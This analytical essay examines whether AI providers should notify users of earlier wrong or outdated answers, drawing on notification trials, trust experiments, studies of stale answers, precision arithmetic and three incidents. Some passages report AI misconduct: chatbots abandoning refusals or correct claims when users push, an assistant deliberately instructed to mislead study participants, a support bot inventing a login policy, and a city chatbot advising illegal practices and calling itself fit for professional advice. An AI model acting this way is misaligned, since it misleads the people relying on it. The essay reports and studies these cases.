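In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. In early 2024 they delivered about 247,000 emails to authors who had cited articles in one group, and sent none about the other. Over a one-year follow-up that began three months later, the two groups of articles collected new citations at almost the same rate (difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041).

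Of the 15,667 email recipients who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions. But the trial counted new citations by anyone, including scientists who never got an email, and an author who has cited a paper once may have no plans to cite it again. So the emails could have changed what some recipients did without changing the total much.

Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, looked at whether people alerted to retractions corrected their own published work. They identified 88 systematic reviews (articles that summarise all the research on a question) and clinical guidelines that relied on 27 retracted trials in osteoporosis and neurology. They judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 45 publications, 39 of them substantially. In 2020 they emailed authors about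 86 of the 88 publications, and in some cases emailed journal editors too. They received replies about 44. A year later, authors and journals had corrected nine.

Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but did not produce more corrections. Corrections were also no more common where the retracted trials mattered more, which resembles the weak link between danger and response in product recalls. Every group received emails, so the trial cannot show how many of the nine corrections would have happened without them.

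Delay may explain part of the poor response. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes an observational study of clinical trials that had drawn complaints. Journals' notices appeared on average five years after publication. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication whether or not there was a notice, so the typical notice appeared when citations were already at or past their peak.

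The emails to server operators about Heartbleed did much better, probably in part because the operators were protecting their own machines, while an author who corrects an old article does extra work for the benefit of strangers. A person about to pay for a training course is more like the server operator, since they also benefit from acting on the notice, as long as it arrives before they pay.

### Trust after an AI makes a mistake

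A user who receives a correction notice also learns that the assistant makes mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people use that information. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four of these, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

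On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of those who had used the always-right version and 61% of those who had used the always-wrong one. The 61% is striking after four errors in a row, but the researchers had picked the question each student felt least sure about, and about 40% would have switched by chance.

Later experiments removed the feedback for some participants and used questions on which people were more confident. Overall, people who learned the correct answers followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. People without feedback could not tell from the conversation alone which kind they had, and they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time.

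Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice often comes late or never. A correction notice would supply some of that feedback, and so might also help users judge the assistant's other answers. That gives providers a reason to stay quiet, because users who learn of errors may become harder to persuade. When students received feedback, the assistant that was right half the time persuaded 77% of those who disagreed with it on the first question but only 54% on the fourth.

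The students were also poor at telling why an assistant had been wrong. Those whose assistant was always wrong rated honest error (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and deliberate deception (5.9) as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them. Some users may suspect deception even when a provider admits an innocent mistake.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. They did not know how the AI worked, which made it the unknown DGP, or data-generating process, of the title. The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants were right about 62% of the time before its advice and 66%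 after it.

People who were nearly certain changed their estimates substantially when the AI contradicted them, but on average they stayed on the same side of 50%. Those who had put the chance at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI recommended "over". Those who had put it at 90% or more lowered theirs from 97.6% to 77.6% when it recommended "under". The AI was challenging people's own judgement, not its own earlier advice, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to a correction notice. It still suggests that a brief contradiction can fail to reverse a firm belief.

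The researchers then examined what happened after the AI made a mistake that seemed obvious to the participant. They counted one whenever a participant who had revised an estimate at least once before was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant changed the estimate by no more than five percentage points. This happened 3,122 times, in 5.2% of the rounds. Participants revised their estimates in 10.7% of the rounds that came right after, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

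One blunder seems to reduce the AI's influence by much less than the half seen in the raw data, because the people who ignore the AI in one round are mostly people who ignore it in general. After the researchers controlled for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the gap in how often people revised shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant. The drop in how far people moved toward the recommendation was still significant, but it too was only 0.7 points. The participants never learned whether the AI had really been wrong.

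Participants in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) learned beforehand that the AI could miss images that look easy to people. The researchers included this warning because earlier studies had found that people may overreact to a single bad recommendation from an algorithm. A similar warning might reduce the effect of a later correction notice, though the experiment did not set out to test the warning.

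The AI did not admit an error in any of these experiments. Participants learned of errors from the researchers or noticed them themselves. Users might lose less trust in an assistant if it admits an error than if somebody else exposes it, or an admission might draw their attention to errors they would never have noticed. These results don't show which is more likely.

### General warnings and alert fatigue

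Many assistants already display a general notice that AI can make mistakes, which costs little and doesn't require identifying which answer was wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle inaccurate AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the standard ChatGPT warning took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

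The second result suggests that a warning that lowers trust in all of a system's answers makes people doubt the correct ones too, without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. More specific information looks more promising. When researchers described where a system tended to fail, people caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, apparently because it made checking easier, while adding explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In the faces experiment, telling half the participants the AI's accuracy rates barely changed how they used its advice, which fits this pattern.

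Blanchard and colleagues caution that most of the studies measured only whether people relied on an answer. Few measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it, so a warning could have failed because people didn't doubt the answer or because they didn't try to check it.

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% reported checking its output at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system. Others checked only when an answer looked suspicious, which would miss an outdated tax rule that sounds plausible.

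The respondents also marked phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. Likes outnumbered dislikes by four to one for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council, recommend giving people clear advice on how to check instead of vague, repeated warnings. Their evidence is about what people say they do and which wording they prefer, and actual behaviour can be different, as the medical students showed.

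The worry about alert fatigue is that people stop responding to warnings as they accumulate. The survey shows that people dislike repeated warnings, but it did not measure whether they respond less to a tenth notice than to a first. Developers accepted a smaller share of update requests from a tool that proposed every available update. This is more suggestive of alert fatigue, but it does not come from a controlled comparison.

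Gonçalves and colleagues also found that people responded less to new evidence after a retraction. A provider that wrongly withdraws a sound answer and later reinstates it might therefore struggle to restore the user's original belief.

### Delay, money and health

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and the correct answer came immediately afterward. In the faces experiment, the median participant settled on a final estimate about seven seconds into each round and finished all 160 rounds in 40 minutes. Neither experiment gave people time to act on bad advice before learning it was bad.

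In the tax example, three months pass between the answer and the payment. Walter and Tukachinsky found that delay weakens corrections. Retractions of older information are also harder to use than retractions of the latest item. Someone who reads a notice in June may not remember what they thought about the course before the assistant said yes. They may also have given up a job or turned down another course. They then have to decide whether to undo something, while the laboratory tasks mostly asked for an opinion.

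The stakes in the laboratory were also small. The students took part for course credit, and a good estimate in the faces experiment could earn a $6 bonus. With thousands of dollars or a medical treatment at risk, people might read a notice much more carefully. They might also resist it, because accepting that the credit does not apply means accepting a loss. Kovach and colleagues say future experiments should test higher stakes.

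Avenell's trial did involve health, since doctors use reviews and guidelines to choose treatments, yet only nine publications changed. But the risk fell on patients, not on the authors who received the emails. A test closer to the case of AI advice would follow the Heartbleed design. A provider would write to half the affected users immediately and to the rest a little later. The delay would be hard to justify for a dangerous error, so the test would suit mistakes that do little harm if left uncorrected for a week.

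## How often AI answers go out of date, and whether the people who got them can be found

A provider could run such a trial only if it knew which of its answers were wrong and who had received them. Since 2025 researchers have measured wrong and outdated answers in several ways, mostly by checking an answer on the day an assistant gives it. Their results show how often something like variant (a) of the tax example happens. There is less evidence on variant (b), in which a correct answer goes out of date before the user acts, and it is less direct.

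### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules make a good test because officials publish the right answers and a mistake can lose someone their vote. In 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode). The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what voters type. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate.

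The researchers judged that only 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. More than half of the wrong answers therefore contained no material errors, and if a provider sent a notice about every wrong answer, most of the notices would be about minor mistakes.

One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's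 API and web answers and found them similar.

An earlier study had a higher figure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of the chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. "Incomplete" is a looser test than "inaccurate", which may explain much of the gap. Neither figure separates answers that were once true from answers that never were, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from a change in the rules. These errors could affect many people. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them.

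### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, it publishes a dated notice that anyone can look up. An AI assistant that still relies on the paper has missed a correction the journal already made.

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm*, drew attention to AI answers that rely on retracted papers. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The magazine then put questions based on the same papers to AI tools for researchers. Consensus cited 18 of the 21, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, and none of them mentioned a retraction. Consensus later added retraction data from several sources, and in a repeat test in August 2025 it cited five. The added data fixed most of the problem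 for new answers but did not correct answers that users had already received.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, ran a larger test in September 2024. They chose 217 heavily publicised articles that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had drawn other serious concerns. They asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to rate the quality of each article's research from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The test is now mainly of historical interest because it used a small model without web search.

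They also took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the replies were positive. One claim, from an article retracted in 2012, concerned an early species of cheetah known only from a fossil that turned out to be a forgery. The training cutoff doesn't explain this, because only eight of the 217 articles had drawn their first serious concerns after it.

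An accident in the study suggests a better explanation. For two further articles, the researchers had submitted the retraction notice in place of the abstract. The model rated those 1.01 and 1.13 on a four-point scale, while 73% of the other articles averaged between 3 and 4. So the model could use a notice included in its input, but it did not connect a notice published elsewhere with the article it was rating. Gracia's work on errors in EU legislation suggested the same.

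Later models do somewhat better. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots which study had reached a given conclusion, drawing the conclusions from 93 retracted stem-cell papers. Of ChatGPT's answers, 74 relied on retracted papers, and 46 or 47 of those disclosed the retraction (the paper gives both figures). For xAI's Grok 3, 32 of 69 such answers disclosed it. Only one DeepSeek answer relied on a retracted paper, mostly because 82 of its answers contained invented references. The questions pointed to particular papers, so naming them was reasonable, and the error was leaving out the retraction.

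Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted articles, with five questions about each. The last two questions asked directly whether the journal had retracted the article, and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. Three tools marketed specifically for research did so for none. The researchers scored strictly, marking phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong if the answer did not say that the journal had retracted the article. That strictness seems fair for a reader deciding whether to rely on a trial.

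### A reform that models know about but don't apply

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and reduced its wards, the smallest units, from 10,035 to 3,321. An address that was correct on June 30 could be out of date the next day. This is probably the best natural experiment available on variant (b), because the date is exact, official tables list every change, and some places did not change.

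*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the reform, and at least 20 knew about it. But when asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. They gave only the old province, without warning the user, in 14% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the question included a date after the reform, some models' accuracy rose to as much as 100%.

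Where the date appeared also mattered. Many companies put today's date in their assistant's system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't normally see. With the date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68–100% of the time. With an "as of" phrase in the question and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen designed these last comparisons after seeing their first results, and used only 80 addresses and a single run, so a repeat test might give different percentages.

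Giving a model documents reduces outdated answers but does not eliminate them. When the researchers supplied both an old and a new passage about the same place, small models that had no prior information about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. Five models that already had it gave outdated answers 0–5% of the time, though these were also larger or came from other companies. For months after a law changes, a web search also returns a mix of old and new pages.

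Models handle most changed facts better than the changes to Vietnamese provinces. In another study that Phan and Nguyen describe, of people in positions such as public office, four models favoured the previous holder over the current one in only 4–10% of the changes they could still recall. A reform that changes thousands of names at once, after decades of text using the old ones, may be close to the worst case. Tax law falls between these cases. Phan and Nguyen also mention a test on Vietnamese law in which models tended to pick outdated legislation over the 2024 and 2025 texts.

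### How fast a stored answer ages

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, offer an indirect measure of how long an answer stays right. Researchers keep using a benchmark's answer key after it is written, so its answers can go out of date, as saved advice can.

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the answer keys of several popular benchmarks with current facts. As of July 19, 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive items were out of date, with the highest share in BoolQ, a relatively old set of yes/no questions. These percentages cover only questions whose answers can change, and the keys were years old, so someone who acts on an answer after three months runs a smaller risk. The outdated keys marked correct answers as wrong, and models generally agreed more with current facts than with the keys. A provider that checked old conversations against an outdated reference would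 make the same mistake and send corrections to users whose answers were right.

Some answers need checking far more often than others. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) introduces a set of 4,031 questions labelled by how often the answer changes and whether that frequency depends on context. An income limit for a tax credit, for example, may stay the same for most of a year, then become uncertain from week to week while a legislature debates a tax bill. With labels like these, a provider could check volatile answers often and skip stable ones, such as the boiling point of water.

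None of these studies measured the share of advice that was right when the assistant gave it but wrong by the time the user acted, which is the figure that matters most for a duty to update. Measuring it would require a provider's own records, or volunteers willing to share their saved answers and say what they did with them.

### The same question, a different answer

In variant (c), the provider replaces the model and the new one disagrees with the old. The study of retracted papers included two generations of ChatGPT, and the newer one did slightly better, with fully correct answers on eight articles compared with six for the older one.

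An AI's answers can also change when the model stays the same. *AI and Elections*, a study by the US election group States United, reports that in February 2026 Google's AI stopped writing summaries for many election questions and showed lists of links instead. Anthropic recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve its replies to people who ask for voting advice. Phan and Nguyen describe research in which changing only the date in the system prompt moved models' scores by up to 14 points on tests unrelated to time.

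Answers also vary by chance. Labenbacher and colleagues asked every question twice, and the rating switched between right and wrong in 2 of 75 cases for ChatGPT 4 and 19 of 75 for Consensus. Thelwall and colleagues found 38 claims that the model's answers described as true at least once in ten attempts. For five of those claims, at least one other answer described the claim as unproven or untrue.

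A provider that re-checks old answers by asking again may also get false retractions, because models tend to give way when a user pushes. Natangelo gives the invented example of an assistant that says the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism and then, when the user insists that they do, replies that the user may be right. Something similar happened when NPR reporters, posing as liberal and conservative voters, asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, which often mentioned that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave them lists of candidates. Bot Mutiny quotes Grok first refusing outright and then offering "a simple, quick list".

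NPR used few prompts, and a model that drops a refusal won't necessarily drop a correct fact. Still, re-checking advice by asking something like "are you sure?" risks making the model abandon good advice. It would be safer to ask the original question afresh, giving the model today's date and the text of the current rule, and to have a different process compare the two answers. In the tax example, the model would need the statute as it stood in March as well as the one in force in June. Otherwise it can't tell an answer that was wrong from the start from one that became wrong.

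### Detecting an error and describing it

A notice system has to detect an error, describe it precisely, search stored conversations for it, assess whether each user was affected, and deliver the notice.

Outdated answers are easiest to find when someone else keeps a list of what has changed. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now draws on data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors them for changes during the election period. OpenAI uses the data for new answers, but a record of changes could also show which old answers had expired. Retracted articles are listed too, and Thelwall and colleagues got 56,705 of them by combining two databases. No such list exists for the misread tax rule in variant (a), so the provider has to depend on complaints, outside researchers or its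 own tests, which have to cover the ways people actually ask. In Gardner's study, the systems refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, a difference that a provider testing only in English would miss.

Outside research often lacks the detail a provider needs to notify users. A finding that one answer in ten was wrong gives the provider a reason to investigate, but doesn't identify the users affected. To notify them, the provider needs to know which claim was false, when its assistant made it, and what kind of person it would hurt. For variant (b), the provider might look for users who were told between January and May that they qualify for the credit, whose household income is between the new limit and the old one, and whose course fees fall due after the change.

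Correcting old answers precisely is hard even with an official list of changes, as Vietnam's ward reform shows. Phan and Nguyen built their tables from the government's conversion list, which has 10,565 pairs of old and new wards. They checked it against the legal texts and found three wrong codes and one missing pair. An independent list had 32 further pairs that contradicted the legal texts, mostly because different wards shared a name. The reform also split 441 old wards between two or more new ones. A provider could tell a user who had asked about an address in one of these that the ward no longer exists, but could not say which ward replaced it without knowing the street. The reform left the name and type of 127 wards unchanged, so a notice telling people there that they have a new ward would be false.

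### Searching conversations and judging who was affected

Users word the same question in many ways. Vietnamese users often leave out the accent marks that distinguish one name from another, so Phan and Nguyen included 400 addresses without them. Names can also be ambiguous. In over 1,600 cases, a new ward kept the name of one of the old wards it was formed from, so the name alone does not identify which ward the user meant. In English, one user asks about "the training credit", another pastes a brochure, and a third asks whether a course is "worth it after tax". A keyword search would miss the third. A search by meaning, which uses a language model to compare what two texts mean, would probably find it, along with many conversations that only resemble it.

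The provider then has to decide whether the error mattered to this user, which may require combining facts from several conversations. The user's household income, for example, might appear only in a chat about a mortgage. Memory notes are a poor substitute for the full text of those conversations. Natangelo describes a system that stored a food allergy the user mentioned in one session but did not retrieve it when the user planned meals four sessions later. The same failure in a notice system would leave out the people with the strongest claim to a warning.

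A provider's records do not always show whether a correction affects the user. Some users ask on behalf of a parent or a friend, or out of curiosity, and others decide not to follow the advice. The provider can word the notice conditionally ("if your household income is above the new limit, the credit no longer applies to you") and let users judge whether it affects them. Some recipients will be unaffected, but the notice will still be true for them.

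### Delivering the notice, and the people it can't reach

Whether a provider can send a notice depends mostly on how the user got the answer.

| How the user got the answer | What the provider is likely to hold | Who could warn the user |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in, with the chat still saved | The conversation and contact details | The provider |
| Signed in, in a chat since deleted or a temporary one | Nothing, or a copy for a limited time | Nobody, once the copy is gone |
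| Through another company's chatbot | A business account, sometimes without the conversations | That company, if it kept records |
| Without an account | At most a log that is hard to link to a person | The press, or a notice on the site |
| From an open-weight model on their own computer | Nothing | Nobody but the user |
| Second-hand, from a friend or a document | The first user's conversation | The first user |

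ChatGPT saves chats by default, so the first case probably covers a good part of consumer use. People often delete chats for privacy, and a provider that secretly kept copies in order to send corrections later would defeat that purpose. It could also raise data protection issues.

People who get advice through a business's chatbot are harder to find. When a company builds a chatbot on another firm's model, as in the airline case, the model's developer may see only text from one business account. OpenAI and other providers have also offered some business customers zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want such terms, but their customers are among the people wrong advice harms most. The developer could still warn the business, which would then have to search its own records. The correction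 would also depend on a second organisation, which may do nothing, as can happen when a laboratory sends a revised genetic result to a clinician.

People can read Google's AI Overviews without signing in. Google can correct what these readers were told only by giving a better answer next time or making a public announcement. Public announcements worked badly for household products.

Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, publish the model itself for anyone to download. When people run these models on their own machines, as Phan and Nguyen did with eight models, the developers have no record of what they ask. Developers could publish a list of known errors, as software publishers do in advisories, and the people who run the models could check it. A developer may not even know about the many programs built on modified copies of its model.

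Copied answers are a problem for every kind of provider. A user may forward the March answer to a spouse, paste it into a spreadsheet or repeat it to a colleague who is thinking of taking the same course. Labenbacher and colleagues worry about the same problem in research, where a retracted study can get into a review through an AI summary and then influence doctors who never used the tool.

If the provider has a user's address, sending a message is technically easy. ChatGPT has offered scheduled tasks since January 2025 and can notify users when a task finishes, so a user could ask in March for the income limit to be checked again on June 1. But the user has to think of that in advance. A notice that the provider sends on its own initiative avoids this problem but can expose private information, since a message that refers to a question about a pregnancy test or a debt can appear on a shared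 screen. A vaguer message ("one of your earlier answers has changed") protects the user's privacy but gives them less reason to open it, and fraudsters can easily imitate it.

### The precision of a notice system

Suppose a provider holds 100 million conversations and an error affected 2,000 of them. Its detector, which does both the searching and the judging, finds 90% of those 2,000. The provider sends 1,800 correct notices and misses 200 people.

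The detector also makes mistakes on the other 99,998,000 conversations. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, it sends about 100,000 wrong notices. The total is about 101,800, of which 1,800 are right, so the precision is 1.8%. More than 98 of every 100 people who receive a notice would be reading about a problem they don't have. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Unaffected conversations wrongly flagged | Wrong notices | Right notices | Precision |
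|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 1,800 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 1,800 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 | 1,800 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 | 1,800 | 95% |

A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is too high here because only two in every 100,000 conversations are affected, though it would be excellent in most uses of AI. If *p* is the share of conversations affected, *s* the share of those that the detector finds and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision, the share of flagged conversations that are really affected, is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, precision reaches 50% only if *f* falls to about *sp*, which in this example is 1.8 in 100,000. Finding more of the affected conversations hardly helps. A detector that caught 99% of them, with false alarms still at one in 1,000, would have a precision of 1.9%.

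Asking the questions again would do much worse than anything in the table. ChatGPT 4, the most consistent tool in the study by Labenbacher and colleagues, changed between right and wrong on 2.7% of repeated questions. At that rate, re-asking 100 million questions would produce about 2.7 million disagreements where nothing had changed. The comparison is rough because it relies on only 75 pairs of difficult questions. Asking ten times and accepting only unanimous answers would remove much of the randomness, but not errors that the model makes consistently. In Thelwall's test, the model rated 12 of the 61 claims from retracted articles as true all ten times.

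The more promising approach is to run the detector on fewer conversations. Suppose a first filter selects the 50,000 conversations that mention the tax credit, including 1,900 of the 2,000 affected ones. The same detector, with the same false alarm rate of one in 1,000, would then produce 1,710 correct notices and about 48 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 1.8% to 97%, but 90 more affected people would not be notified.

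That figure is too optimistic, because the conversations left after filtering are the confusing ones. They come from people who asked about the right credit but had an income just below the new limit, or who asked about last year's rules. A detector that almost never flags a chat about recipes could easily flag 5% of these. It would then send about 2,400 wrong notices alongside the 1,710 right ones, for a precision of 42%. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary conversations is therefore a poor guide to how the system will do on the cases that matter.

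It is also hard to show that a detector is as accurate as the bottom row of the table requires. Yao and colleagues included 20 sound papers as a check, and no chatbot called any of them retracted. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, a provider would therefore need about three million unaffected conversations without a false alarm.

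The provider doesn't have to show this before every use. It can draft the notices, hold them back, and have people read a random sample of 200. If the search had a precision of 1.8%, three or four of the 200 would be correct, and the provider would know to narrow the search before sending anything. It could also have people read every draft. At two minutes each, 101,800 drafts would take about 3,400 hours, less than two years of work for one person. A large provider could afford this for a serious error, though not for every small one. However, its employees would be reading the private conversations of 100,000 people whom the error never affected.

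## What companies did after their AI systems gave wrong answers

A provider that learns its AI system has been giving a wrong answer can fix the system, which helps people who ask later, and can notify those who already received the answer. Published accounts of AI incidents describe many fixes but very few notices, though some notices would never appear in such accounts.

### What researchers have counted

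Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to read one news article per entry and list every step that anyone had taken in response. It found at least one step in about 71% of the articles. It then sorted 6,893 entries into 32 types of response, which the researchers had grouped into eight categories.

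None of the 32 types is named for telling past users that an answer was wrong. Of these types, 23 come from an earlier MIT taxonomy, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), which drew on 831 measures in 13 frameworks. That taxonomy lists "notifying affected parties" as one example of a type called Risk Disclosure, along with publishing summaries of risk assessments and reporting large training runs. A company that emailed every affected user could therefore get the same label as one that published a risk summary.

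Popchanovska and colleagues added nine types for responses that the MIT list lacked or did not separate, such as shutting down a feature, paying compensation or denying responsibility. They added no separate type for notices to past users, which is mild evidence that such notices are rare in news reports. The evidence is weak because the researchers compared their draft types with the MIT list and may have put any notices they found under Risk Disclosure.

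Other responses are common. Between 20% and 25% of the classified entries in each database mention a restriction on the system or its use, and between 34% and 45% mention action by a court, the police or a regulator. These figures are rough. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries agreed completely on only 81. The researchers also used only the first article linked to each incident, so they would have missed any correction the company issued later.

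### Air Canada's refund policy

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer about bereavement fares on November 11, 2022. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return ticket on November 16, for C$1,630.36 in total, then applied for the reduced fare on November 17. The two sides were still exchanging emails on February 5, 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

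The airline planned to update the chatbot but did not grant the refund. It offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt reported not accepting.

Moffatt's claim amounted to negligent misrepresentation. To win, a claimant must show that the speaker owed a duty of care and carelessly said something untrue or misleading, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The Civil Resolution Tribunal was not persuaded by the link to the correct page because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. The airline also invoked its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms could have protected it.

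An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way. The tribunal calculated that the two flights should have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges. The damages covered the difference between that and what Moffatt had paid, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

A correction notice in February 2023 would not have helped Moffatt, who already knew the answer was wrong, but it might have helped other customers, whom the decision does not mention. Air Canada did not say how its chatbot worked. If the chatbot gave fixed replies, everyone who asked the same question got the same wrong answer. The airline could have first notified customers who had applied for the fare after travelling, since some of them had probably relied on the chatbot too. The tribunal can order a company to do something as well as to pay, but Moffatt had asked only for money.

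### New York City's chatbot for businesses

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in March 2024. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot answered that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The city had required businesses to accept cash since 2020, so the answer about cash was already wrong when the chatbot launched.

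Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case at a panel that March and said, "That can't happen to government."

Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. The city rewrote the warning on the chatbot's page to call it a beta product and tell visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some of the answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take.

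Almost two years later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called New York City's chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget saving. The city had taken it down by February 4, 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A message on its page said the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website.

These steps helped people who visited later. A café owner who asked about tips in January 2024 and never came back would have learned nothing from them. One who returned in February 2026 would have read that a test was over, but not that the old answer was wrong. The city may not have known who had used the chatbot, because it was on a public web page. But it knew which laws the chatbot had misstated, and it could have published the corrected answers or sent them to every business it had an address for.

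The errors could also hurt people who had never used the chatbot, such as waiters who lost tips or tenants whom a landlord turned away. These people never saw the wrong answer, so they depended on the employer or landlord to find out it was wrong. It is unclear how many people the errors harmed, because the examples came from tests by journalists and curious readers, not from business owners who had acted on the advice.

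### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the company Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. Some emailed customer support and got a reply signed "Sam". According to eWeek, Sam wrote that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI system and had made up the policy.

The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, then posted on Reddit that the support bot's answer was incorrect and apologised (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). The company also refunded the developer who had raised the problem, began labelling AI replies in its support emails and fixed the fault that caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated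 Its Usage Policy*.

Anysphere did more than Air Canada or New York City. Within days, it publicly withdrew a specific false statement in a place where many of the people discussing it would see the correction. But Sam had answered by email, so the company had the address of everyone who received the invented policy. It could easily have searched its support mailbox for replies about logins and sent a follow-up in each thread, and almost every message would have gone to someone who had been given the false policy. The Third Circuit's advice that companies correct a statement through the medium that carried it also supports this approach. None of these accounts mentions such emails. The customers who cancelled because of the invented policy had the most to gain from one, and they were probably among the least likely to keep reading forum posts about Cursor.

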